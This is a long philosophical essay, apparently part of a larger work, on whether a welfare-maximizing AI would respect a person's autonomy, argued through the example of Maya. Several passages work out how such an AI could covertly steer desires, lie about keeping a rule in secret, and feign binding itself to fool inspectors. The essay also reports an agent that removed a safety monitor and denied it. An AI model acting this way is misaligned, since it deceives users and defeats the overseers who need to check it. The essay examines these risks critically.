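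Defenders of informed desires have a better reply. They would count Maya's new wish only if it survived her learning all the relevant facts, including how she came to have it. If she would want her old ambition back after discovering what the AI had done, her wish for the job doesn't count. This rules out desires that depend on lies, and probably many that depend on secrecy.

But a capable AI could aim for desires that pass the test. It could tell her only true facts, choose the ones most likely to persuade her, and wait until she had friends at the office and a life built around her salary. If she then learned what the AI had done, she might say she was glad. Philosophers call preferences that people form to suit their circumstances adaptive preferences, and someone who has held one for ten years may endorse it sincerely.

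The fact that an outside influence caused Maya's new wish doesn't by itself show that she lost anything, because parents, friends and advertisements also cause wishes. Maya may want a restaurant because her grandmother had one. Sumner's condition that a person's values must not come from manipulation would rule out the AI's influence but not her grandmother's. However, a maximizer will recognize a loss only if its theory of welfare already includes that condition. If it began with a simpler theory, it would take Maya's new contentment as evidence that the change was good for her.

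### If people find out

The remaining reply is that people find out about covert interference. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers drew condemnation for an unauthorized experiment in which they covertly used AI-generated comments to try to change the minds of users on a Reddit debate forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the persuasive tactics of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment of this kind. People can object strongly to covert influence even if no one shows that a particular comment harmed them. The forum's users had even invited others to argue with them, while Maya had only asked for help with a spreadsheet.

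Discovery would also do much more harm if the AI steered everybody. Suppose it secretly steers a million people, each of whom gains 1 unit of welfare. Each case has a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered, independently of the others. If even one is discovered, everyone starts to wonder which of their desires are real, and each person loses 2 units. The chance that at least one case is discovered is about 63 percent, so the expected loss is about 1.26 million units, more than the gain of 1 million.

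If the AI becomes ten times better at hiding what it does, the chance of discovery falls to about 10 percent, and the expected loss to about 190,000 units. The expected benefit of steering everyone then far exceeds the expected loss. The risk of discovery is therefore a good reason for a moderately skilled manipulator to hold back, but a weak one for an AI that almost never leaves a trace.

Some of the damage might be repairable. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the conspiracy beliefs their AI had produced. Maya could similarly learn from a correction that restaurants fail less often than she had come to think, but she would still have lost the years in which she might have opened one.

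The AI could also reduce the 2 units directly. If it gradually persuaded people that everyone's desires come from somewhere and that the source hardly matters, they might feel little distress when they learned the truth.

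## Would a welfare maximizer keep a rule against interfering?

So far, the AI has done a new calculation for each person it might interfere with. It could instead adopt a fixed rule, such as "when a competent adult refuses help with a self-regarding choice, stop", and apply it to Maya without calculating. Mill's harm principle is a rule of this kind, and he defended it by its results. The philosopher George Berkeley had already written in 1712 that the good of mankind should determine the rules, and that the rules should then determine what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes him as arguably the first rule consequentialist.

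Consequentialists use rules in at least three ways. An act consequentialist thinks the right act is the one with the best results in the case at hand, but may use rules of thumb to save time. An AI that treated "leave adults alone" as a rule of thumb would drop it as soon as it had a reliable forecast for Maya.

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave rules a bigger role in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as not stealing, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they work out which act would have the best results. They need critical thinking to choose their principles, and to decide what to do when principles conflict or a case is highly unusual. Hare still thought that an act's results determine whether it is right. But he thought someone with a good upbringing would rarely calculate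 them, because people who feel sure they have found an exception are often wrong.

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, from *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), goes further. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. If that code forbids overriding Maya, overriding her is wrong even when it would certainly do more good.

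### Why people need rules and an archangel doesn't

Almost no consequentialist recommends calculating the results of every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons. People often don't know what their acts will lead to, and finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when they are rushed, the calculation is complicated, or their own interests are involved. Finally, if people knew that everyone else was calculating, they might expect their neighbors to lie and steal whenever the neighbors had convinced themselves that it was for the best.

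A town official deciding whether Maya may open her restaurant might have twenty minutes for her file and a brother-in-law who owns the noodle shop across the street. If he blocks applicants whenever he feels sure he should, many of those decisions will be bad. He would probably do better to follow a rule of leaving applicants alone, even though the rule is sometimes wrong.

Hare imagined a being without these faults and called it the archangel. It has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so it can work out the best act in any situation and doesn't need intuitive principles. Its opposite is the "prole", who has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and can only follow rules. Hare thought real people have something of both.

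A very capable AI would be much closer to the archangel than the official is. It would still have limited computing time and incomplete information about Maya, but these limits justify only a rule of thumb, which it could drop as it improved. The worry about what other people will expect depends instead on what Maya and her neighbors can know about the AI, and they don't become better informed when the AI becomes smarter.

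Hare's principles might also give an AI less guidance than he hoped. In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) argues that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to calculate very often. "Respect people's choices" conflicts with "prevent serious harm" whenever someone's choice would seriously harm her. An AI that calculated whenever its principles conflicted would calculate in most of the cases where it considered interfering, including Maya's.

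### Rule worship and endless exceptions

In 1956, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone should obey a rule when she knows that breaking it would do more good. That the rule usually works is no reason to obey it here, because she knows this case is an exception. She can also count the harm her example might do by weakening a useful rule. If breaking the rule would still do more good, Smart thought, obeying it is just rule worship.

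In *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, Rajczi (2016) quotes one of Smart's examples. A man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. He is later rescued, nobody else knows about the promise, and a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart thought he should give it to the hospital. An AI that had promised to respect Maya's refusal, and could steer her without anyone finding out, would be in a similar position.

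Rule consequentialists reply that the best code would include a rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. This exception applies only when the stakes are very large, so Maya's possible loss of one unit wouldn't trigger it. But a maximizer adds up losses across people. If a million people are about to make mistakes like Maya's, stopping them all would gain a million units, which could easily look like preventing a disaster. The rule against interfering would protect Maya only if the exception were limited to losses that are disastrous for one person, and the AI would still have to judge which losses those were.

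David Copp, in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, answers Smart by treating rule consequentialism as a theory about the nature and point of morality, not as a direct rival to act consequentialism. This answer may help philosophers looking for the best account of morality, but it doesn't help a welfare maximizer, which already has an aim and only needs to work out how to achieve it.

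David Lyons raised a different problem in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Suppose the rule is "never override a competent adult's self-regarding choice", but overriding Maya would do more good. Then "never override, except in cases like Maya's" is a better rule. The same argument applies to every other case where overriding would do more good. Once the rule contains all these exceptions, it requires exactly the same acts as act consequentialism.

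The usual reply is that the best rules are the ones with the best results when people learn and accept them, and people can't learn endless exceptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complicated code is worth 5 units more than a simple one once people have accepted it, but teaching it subtracts 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code. The simple code is therefore better by 1 unit overall.

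An AI could learn the complicated code with almost no effort. If installing either code reduced welfare by 0.1 units, the complicated one would still come out 5 units ahead. So the difficulty of learning complicated rules is a good reason for people to keep theirs simple, but a very weak one for an AI.

Another part of the reply is about temptation. A person who has learned forty exceptions to "don't steal" will find that one of them applies whenever he wants something. A welfare maximizer wants nothing for itself, but an error in its theory of welfare could have the same effect. If the theory counted only pleasure, for example, the maximizer would find an exception to the rule against interfering whenever people gave up pleasure for something else.

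### Keeping the rule in public and breaking it in private

The AI could also announce the rule but break it only when nobody would notice. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that a utilitarian might rightly do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, or teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others.

Sidgwick knew that most people would reject the idea that secret morality is expedient, and he thought it was useful that they did. He concluded, in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), that this doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric", meaning that only a few people should know about it.

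This policy would give the AI the benefits of both courses. The public rule would prevent the loss of trust listed under S in the ledger, and undetected steering would cause no resentment under C. If Maya asked whether the AI ever made secret exceptions, an AI following Sidgwick's reasoning would say no. An AI that kept the rule would also say no, so she would learn nothing by asking.

Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, explains that standard act consequentialism judges teaching a principle or blaming someone by its results, like any other act. Announcing a rule and following it are then separate acts, and the best choice may be to do one without the other. Hooker instead thinks that right and wrong depend on rules suitable for public acceptance, which would exclude secret exceptions.

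Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors, because it has a small elite who know the true theory manage everybody else through a simpler morality that the elite don't believe. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams connects this secrecy to a gap in Sidgwick's theory between the impartial justification of morality and the dispositions people live by. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly.

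They seem to be right about what consequentialism implies, which is bad for Maya. Williams's label describes what is insulting about being ruled this way, but a maximizer will count the insult only if it makes someone's life worse.

Sidgwick's policy has a practical weakness because his reasoning is public. Anyone who knows that an AI is a welfare maximizer can repeat that reasoning and conclude that the AI will break its rule whenever nobody is looking. Announcing the rule would then reassure no one, and people would lose trust even if the AI never steered anybody. To keep their trust, the AI would have to hide its aim as well as its acts, or give people a way to check what it does.

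### Why other people need a simple public rule

Lyons's argument covers only how easily the AI can learn the exceptions, but Maya has to understand them too. Before she gives notice at work, she needs to know whether the AI will block her loan. If it decides case by case, the answer depends on a forecast she can't reproduce.

If the AI tells her today what it plans to do, she can't rely on its answer as long as it remains free to act on a new forecast. The forecast might change in March, when a large chain rents the building next door. If the AI promises not to act on the new forecast, it has adopted a rule for her case.

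A simple rule is also easier to check. Suppose the rule is "never block a lawful loan for the borrower's own good". If the AI blocks Maya's loan and gives her own good as the reason, any clerk at the bank can see it has broken the rule. If the rule is instead "block a loan only when this increases total welfare", the clerk can't tell whether the AI has broken it, because a sound AI, a mistaken one and one that criminals have hijacked could all block the same loan and give the same explanation.

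These arguments depend on the limits of the people around the AI and don't assume that the AI itself is biased or badly informed. They become stronger as the gap between the AI's abilities and people's abilities grows.

However, people can detect open overrides much more easily than steering. A rule against "manipulating" Maya would be nearly useless, since nobody could agree on when the AI had broken it. More specific rules would work better. They could require the AI to give everyone the same failure and survival rates for restaurants, stop raising a subject after a refusal, and keep a record of its messages that an outsider can read. The AI could still steer people in ways these rules didn't cover, but it would have fewer options.

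Philosophers disagree about whether trust needs firm rules. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that trust would break down among people who were all known to be act utilitarians. David Lewis and Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it would not. Their argument was roughly that once people expect the truth, lying to them usually does harm, so an act utilitarian has a reason to be truthful. Similarly, if Maya has quit her job because the AI promised to leave her alone, interfering will hurt her more than it would have without the promise.

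Lewis and Singer are probably right about most ordinary promises. But this reason for keeping a promise is only as strong as the harm from breaking it, and if the AI steers Maya without her noticing, she will never know it broke its promise.

### A rule for every AI that believes itself benevolent

A developer can't write a permission that applies only to AIs with good judgment, because AIs with bad judgment may believe it applies to them too. Imagine 100 AIs, each of which believes it is benevolent and knows what is good for people. Ninety are right, and each would raise welfare by 1 unit by overriding people. Ten have a serious error in their theory of welfare, and each would lower it by 20 units.

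If they all override, the total is 90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110, or an average of −1.1 per AI, compared with zero if they all follow a rule against overriding. The rule therefore has better results, even though nine out of ten of these AIs would do good by breaking it.

More generally, if a share p of the AIs are mistaken, the average result of overriding is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p. This is negative whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a mistaken AI does:

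| Loss from each mistaken AI, if each sound AI gains 1 | The rule wins if more than this share are mistaken |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The harm of wrongly blocking a loan will rarely be 20 times the benefit of rightly blocking one. If Maya's restaurant were certain to succeed and the AI stopped her, she would lose the 1 unit that success would bring, plus any benefit of deciding for herself. So the argument for a firm rule is weak for single loans alone, but much stronger for interference that affects many people and is hard to reverse, such as changing what a whole generation wants from life. A general permission to override people would also cover far more than loans, so a mistaken AI could use it to do a lot of damage.

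The calculation treats the 100 AIs as separate systems. If they are copies of one model, they may all be sound or all be mistaken. With a 10 percent chance that they are all mistaken, the expected result is still −1.1 per AI. But if they are all mistaken, there is no sound AI to notice the problem.

### Would a reliable AI still comply?

If the only evidence that one of the 90 sound AIs has of its soundness is its own confidence, it can't justify exempting itself from the rule, because the ten mistaken AIs are just as confident. An AI that knows only that it is one of the 100 should think it has a 10 percent chance of being mistaken, and should expect to lose 1.1 units by overriding. It will then leave people alone on ordinary act-consequentialist grounds, even without a commitment to the rule.

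Better evidence would change this. Suppose every sound AI passes a certain test, but only one of the ten mistaken AIs does. Of the 91 that pass, one is mistaken, so an AI that has passed can expect to gain (90 − 20) / 91, or about 0.77 units, by overriding. "Leave people alone unless you have passed the test" would also be a better rule than "leave people alone", because it would produce an average of 0.7 units across all 100 AIs instead of zero. So Lyons's argument applies again, with passing the test as the exception.

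A lot depends on who runs the test. If each AI tests itself, the mistaken ones will judge their answers by their own mistaken theory of welfare, so all ten will pass and the average will fall back to −1.1. If outsiders run the test and publish the results, people will at least know which AIs may override them. The rule would still be simple and public, but it would not protect Maya from the AIs that passed.

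Outsiders could fairly easily test an AI's forecasts about restaurants. It would be much harder to test whether the AI gave the right weight to achievement and security, because people disagree about what the right weight is. An AI with excellent forecasts and a bad theory of welfare might therefore pass outsiders' tests easily.

If the AI does have good evidence that it is reliable, its promise to follow the rule may mean very little. The promise gives Maya extra protection only if the AI would keep it even when it expected to do more good by breaking it. Otherwise, she is protected only when leaving her alone produces the most welfare, which was already true without the promise. Critics of Hare's two-level view similarly object that someone who knows her principles are only useful guidelines has less reason to feel bound by them than a religious believer who keeps a commandment because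 God requires it.

The rule consequentialist can answer that she has no overriding aim of maximizing welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she may mainly want to act in ways that she can defend impartially, and may believe that she does this by following the best rules. She can then coherently obey a rule even when breaking it would do more good. But a welfare maximizer does have that overriding aim, so it can't give this answer.

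It could, however, have a reason to change itself. Suppose a million people would each gain 0.3 units from knowing that the AI could never override them, while overriding 50,000 of them would add 50,000 units. Making itself unable to override anyone would add 300,000 units, which is more than it would lose, so it should do that, perhaps by giving up its access to the banks or asking its engineers to retrain it. Afterward it would leave Maya alone even if it expected to do more good by stopping her, so it would no longer be a welfare maximizer, at least on this subject.

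But if the AI could convincingly pretend to have bound itself, it would get both the 300,000 units from reassurance and the 50,000 from secret overrides. It would have a reason to bind itself for real only if people could tell the difference. So this argument protects Maya only to the extent that people can inspect the AI without being deceived.

Human developers, by contrast, are often biased, hurried and badly informed, and they don't know whether the next AI they build will be one of the 90 or one of the 10. So all the ordinary arguments for firm rules apply to them when they decide what an AI may do.

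### What developers write for present models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and neither company asks its models to maximize welfare. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

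In its new Model Spec, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked and help her think again, for example by suggesting that she will regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

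This would rule out a common justification for interfering with Maya. Under the Spec, a model could tell her that she might well change her mind if she saw more restaurant accounts, but it could not block her loan on the grounds that a better-informed Maya would want it to.

OpenAI's reasons go beyond welfare. In its March commentary, OpenAI argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would end up deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The objection is to one company having so much influence, so it would apply even if the company's moral views were good.

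OpenAI has also described its goal in terms that sound more like maximizing. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must preserve individual agency. Taken literally, this aim has the same weakness as Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, since an AI might stop Maya to keep her out of debt. The Spec protects her better because it bans the model from substituting its judgment for hers, whatever the effect on her later options.

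Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company intends for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's corresponding document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution defines autonomy as respecting people's right to make informed decisions about matters within their own lives. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, if someone wanted help with something legal that endangered only themselves, Claude was to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor their autonomy.

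Both documents therefore present autonomy as a value of its own. OpenAI lists human agency alongside care and harm minimization without deriving it from them, and Anthropic asks Claude to weigh autonomy against welfare, which would make little sense if autonomy mattered only as a means to welfare. This doesn't prove that either company values autonomy apart from its results, because a developer who cared only about welfare might write the same thing. A model that had learned to respect autonomy because it increases welfare would have a reason to make an exception whenever it thought that interfering would increase welfare more.

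Giving autonomy a value of its own also doesn't make it a firm rule, because anything Claude weighs can be outweighed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values often conflict. An AI that uses judgment can handle unusual cases better, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when it has gone wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Claude’s new constitution* reports a related worry that training Claude to have long-term goals makes it more likely to undermine human control for the greater good, even with hard constraints. Some people the commenter knows prefer models that mainly follow instructions, which they associate with OpenAI.

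Anthropic wrote in *Claude's new constitution* that publishing such documents lets people tell which of Claude's behaviors the company intended. If Maya found out that Claude had secretly steered her out of her restaurant, she could at least show that this was not what Anthropic had promised.

But both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A model's own assurance that it follows the rules is therefore poor evidence that it does, though nothing in the report suggests that the agent was trying to increase anyone's welfare.

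## What if one person's freedom lowers other people's welfare?

Anthropic's guidance about favoring autonomy concerned choices that endanger only the person who makes them, and Mill's harm principle protects those choices most firmly. Most of the reasons for restraint are limited in the same way. If Maya knows her own feelings best, or grows by making her own decisions, that is a reason to let her decide matters that mainly concern her. But a welfare maximizer also counts the effects of her choice on everyone else. These effects are E in the ledger, which has been zero except where her restaurant might teach other people something.

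In the version with the smaller loan, G was 0.6 and an open override would have lowered welfare by 0.7, so the AI let her open the restaurant. Now suppose that if she doesn't open it, she will give her savings to a very effective charity, which would raise strangers' welfare by 3 units in total. G + E is then 3.6, which is more than 0.7, so the AI stops her. It would stop her even if she were right about the restaurant and opening it were certain to make her 2 units better off, because G would be −2 and G + E would still be 1.

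Her refusal can't help her much here. It may lower the AI's estimate of G, but it isn't evidence of how much good the charity does. Even an AI that thought Maya was the best possible judge of her own life would still block the loan.

Or suppose she gives nothing to charity, but her menu depends on factory-farmed chicken. Most of her customers would have eaten chicken somewhere else, so say that her restaurant adds only 1,000 birds a year to the number that farms raise, and that each has a short, bad life worth −0.005 units. Blocking the loan then gains 5 units for others in the first year alone. (These figures are invented, and people disagree enormously about how to compare a chicken's suffering with a person's. At a hundredth of that weight, E would be 0.05 and would hardly matter.)

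The AI could protect the chickens with a milder method than blocking the loan. Blocking it is worth 0.6 + 5 − 0.7 = 4.9. Suppose the AI instead lets Maya open her restaurant but bans factory-farmed meat from every menu in town. If the ban reduces welfare by only 0.05 through lost freedom, resentment and lost trust, this option is worth 5 − 0.05 = 4.95, so the AI would choose it by a margin of 0.05. The charity case has no similar solution because she can't spend the same money twice.

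### How many choices are self-regarding?

Mill imagined a critic objecting that "no person is an entirely isolated being", since anyone who ruins himself also hurts the people who depend on him and leaves the community poorer. He replied that society may step in when someone breaks a definite duty to particular people or puts them at definite risk. For example, he thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. He argued that society can bear vaguer and more indirect harm for the sake of "the greater good of human freedom".

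The size of the vaguer harm matters to a maximizer. Suppose a weekend drive to the coast lowers the welfare of each of 8 billion people by a hundred-billionth of a unit. On the scale assumed earlier, that is like making each of them one standard deviation less happy for a third of a millisecond. Nobody could feel this, so the figure makes sense only as an average, with each person having a tiny chance of a noticeable effect. The total is 0.08 units, which is like making one person one standard deviation less happy for about a month. Almost every choice has some effect of this kind, so an impartial maximizer would find hardly any purely self-regarding choices.

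Effects on other people don't always favor interference. Maya's restaurant would employ a cook and make the street livelier, but it would also take customers from the noodle shop opposite. If the AI can't tell whether such effects are good or bad overall, they cancel out in its estimate, and it decides on other grounds. As its forecasts improve, fewer of these effects cancel out, so it finds more reasons both to stop people from acting and to push them to act.

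Benefits to others can also give the AI a reason to force someone to act, which is easy to overlook. In the discussion of Hayek, each new restaurant gave other people 2 units of welfare on average, which protected Maya because she wanted to open one. Suppose instead that she wants to keep her job. Forcing her to open a restaurant would lower her welfare by 1 unit and raise other people's by 2, so G + E is 1. That is more than 0.7, so the AI forces her. People forced to open restaurants probably discover less than people who choose to. If they discovered half as much, G + E would be zero and the AI would let her keep her job, but only because of that difference.

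### Harming people and failing to help them

Most people would say that Maya harms nobody by spending her savings on a restaurant, and only fails to help others. Mill gives this distinction some weight. He writes that making people answer for the harm they do is the rule, while making them answer for harm they fail to prevent is "comparatively speaking, the exception".

But his exceptions are fairly broad. He thinks society may compel people to give evidence in court, to bear their share of the common defense, and to perform some individual acts of kindness, such as saving a life or protecting the defenseless from ill-treatment. A donation that would save a life looks a lot like one of these acts of kindness, and chickens could reasonably be called defenseless.

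For a welfare maximizer, there is no basic difference between harming people and failing to help them, because strangers who go without 3 units are equally badly off whether Maya took the units from them or never gave them. It can still have practical reasons to treat the two differently.

A ban on harming people restricts them much less than a duty to help strangers as much as possible. Maya can obey a law against theft and still do almost anything she likes this evening, but a duty to help would leave her only one or two options. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought utilitarianism had to allow for this. People value being free from standards that regulate every detail of their lives, so he added a term V for the value of free choice. If the best option produces welfare of W\* and another produces W\*\*, the second is also permissible as long as W\*\* + V is at least W\*. Harsanyi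 gave the example of someone who wants to read a book for entertainment but could be looking after the poor. If looking after the poor produces 10, reading produces 8 and V is 3, the person may read, because 8 + 3 is more than 10.

V has roughly the same effect as A in the ledger, and the same weakness. It protects an evening with a novel, but V would have to be worth about three years of being much happier to protect Maya's savings from the charity.

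The AI's policy on when to interfere also affects incentives. If it interferes only with people who harm others, anyone can avoid interference by harming no one. But if it takes people's savings whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, they can avoid this only by having no savings, so they will work and save less.

There is also usually another way to get the help. If Maya is about to poison a customer, somebody has to stop Maya in particular, but a million other people could fund the charity. The AI could raise the same money through a small, predictable tax on everyone, which would cause much less resentment and fear than canceling individual people's plans. This seems to be the best consequentialist defense of Mill's distinction, although it protects Maya's choice of career better than it protects her money, since the tax might leave her with a smaller kitchen.

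All of this assumes the AI takes the money openly. If the AI instead steers people into loving to give, they keep working and saving, and feel no resentment. If steering has no other drawbacks and gains 3.6 units, little practical reason remains to treat harming people differently from failing to help them.

### Two readers and one book

One person's freedom can affect other people's health, money and suffering, but it can also frustrate their wishes about how others live. Carlsmith called these wishes meddling preferences, and an AI that tries to satisfy preferences has to decide whether to count them.

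The economist Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed how much trouble these wishes can cause. Sen's theorem concerns two modest principles. The first is that each person should have the final say over at least one personal matter, such as what they read. The second, the Pareto principle, is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, it is better. No method of ranking outcomes can respect both principles for every possible set of preferences. In the standard example, a prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of a racy novel between them:

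1. The prude would most like nobody to read it. But he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it.
2. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and he least wants it to go unread.
3. Whether the prude reads it is the prude's business, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
4. Whether the lewd man reads it is the lewd man's business, so the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it.
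5. The best outcome therefore seems to be that the lewd man reads it, and the worst that the prude does. Yet both men prefer the worst to the best.

A maximizer of total satisfaction avoids the contradiction by giving up the first principle. It never violates the Pareto principle, because an outcome that everyone prefers has a higher total. Suppose reading the book would lower the prude's satisfaction by 2 units, and the lewd man's reading it would lower the prude's satisfaction by 4. The lewd man would gain 3 units from reading it himself and 4 from the prude's reading it.

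| Who reads the book | Prude | Lewd man | Total | Total without wishes about the other man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prude | −2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| The lewd man | −4 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that counts every wish, including wishes about what others read, will make the prude read a book he hates. If it counts only what each man wants for himself, it reverses that ranking and gives the book to the man who wants to read it.

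Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) tries to keep both principles by letting people give up their rights. If the two men really prefer that the prude read the book, they can agree to it, and either can refuse if he would rather keep his right. But a maximizer that can predict both men would agree may give the prude the book without asking them.

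### Which wishes should count?

The same problem is much worse when many people dislike a few. Chang recounts an example from Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable, so a utilitarian calculation might favor removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, since no real Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh the Jews' suffering. Chang answers that no one's wish needs to be that strong if enough people share it. If removal lowers the welfare of 1,000 people by 5 units each and raises the welfare of 10 million people by 0.001 units each, the total gain is 10,000 units and the total loss is 5,000.

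Chang seems to be right about the arithmetic. A maximizer could also count every other minority's fear of being next, which may well reverse the result, but it would be strange if that fear were the main thing wrong with the plan.

Harsanyi excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill toward everyone, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. He did not think all preferences about other people were suspect, and points out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness, not their own.

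The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (a different Dworkin from the one who defined paternalism) went further. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what others do or get. He thought equal respect for individuals required ignoring external preferences, whether kind or cruel, because they lead to double counting. Suppose Maya and a bookseller each want the same building with a strength of 5, and ten of Maya's friends each want her to have it with a strength of 1. If their preferences count, Maya wins by 15 to 5 because she is more popular.

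A pure maximizer can't easily accept either reason. Harsanyi's depends on why we should care about welfare, but the AI simply does care about it. If a sadist's pleasure makes his life go better for him, leaving it out makes the total wrong. The maximizer can reply to Dworkin that it counts nobody twice. If satisfying a friend's wish makes her life go better, the maximizer counts that gain once, as part of her welfare.

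The economist Ng offers a reason that fits the maximizer's aim better. He argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern about others' welfare when that concern doesn't affect their own welfare. On a hedonist theory this is obviously right, because a wish that never changes how the prude feels has no effect on his welfare. The AI can then ignore his wish, but it still has to count his distress if he finds out who has the book. Oddly, this means secrecy can help protect freedom, since the solution that loses the least welfare may be to let the lewd man read the book at home and not tell the prude.

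A maximizer could also exclude offense because counting it can prolong it. If people learn that their outrage at Maya's menu can close her restaurant, they have a reason to stay outraged, but if taking offense doesn't get them their way, they may get used to her. Mill thought there was "no parity" between a person's attachment to his own opinion and someone else's offense at it, any more than between an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it. A maximizer can't agree, but it may find that a society works better when everyone acts as if Mill were right.

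### Beings that turn resources into welfare better than people do

Wishes can outweigh Maya's freedom only if enough people have them, but a single being might outweigh it if it could gain enough from her resources. In 1974 Robert Nozick used the name "utility monster" for a being that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that advanced AI could make such beings real. They call these beings super-beneficiaries, partly because "monster" is an offensive word for someone who can live extraordinarily well.

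Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare out of resources than humans do. Some minds might need less energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also run faster, living through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. They might have more intense pleasures too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Designers could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, they could even build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied.

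*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper conflates two possibilities. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or a great many ordinary ones might together have stronger claims. Someone who cares about fairness between individuals may treat these cases very differently, but a welfare maximizer considers only total welfare.

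If digital minds become very numerous, their freedom to copy themselves may also conflict with human welfare. Shulman and Bostrom consider an equal basic income for everyone. If digital minds can copy themselves quickly, each person's share may fall below what a human needs to survive. To prevent this, society would have to favor humans or limit copying, and a similar limit on human parents would violate their reproductive liberty. They suggest that we would accept limits on our own reproduction if we could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

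Shulman and Bostrom are blunt about what follows once super-beneficiaries exist. From a "simple utilitarian perspective", people ought to hand over all resources and let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful. They don't endorse this, and they compare three policies:

| Policy | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: humans get everything | Far below B | Best |
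| B: super-beneficiaries get everything | Best | Disastrous |
| C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent, humans 0.01 percent | About 99.99 percent as good as B | Perhaps 90 percent or more as good as A |

The last figure is less absurd than it looks, because such a world might be very rich. If digital minds made it a million times richer than today's, 0.01 percent of its wealth would be a hundred times everything humans have now.

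### Suicidal compassion?

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats this paper as a warning sign. It argues that utilitarians have great influence at AI companies and might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. It reads policy C as one in which "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium". It adds that utilitarians would almost certainly choose AIs if they had to choose between humans and AIs.

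Parts of the commentary are fair. It correctly says that the paper stops short of advocating policy B. It even misses the paper's starkest sentence, about letting humanity perish, and quotes a milder one saying that total well-being would be greater in a world of digital super-beneficiaries.

But the commentary misleadingly uses that quotation as evidence that some philosophers "seem comfortable" with surrendering the future to AIs. Shulman and Bostrom warn in their abstract that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for humanity, and they end by looking for arrangements in which both humans and digital minds flourish. The commentary also leaves out their point that humans would have a share of a vastly larger total, so "terrarium" gives a poor idea of how much people would have.

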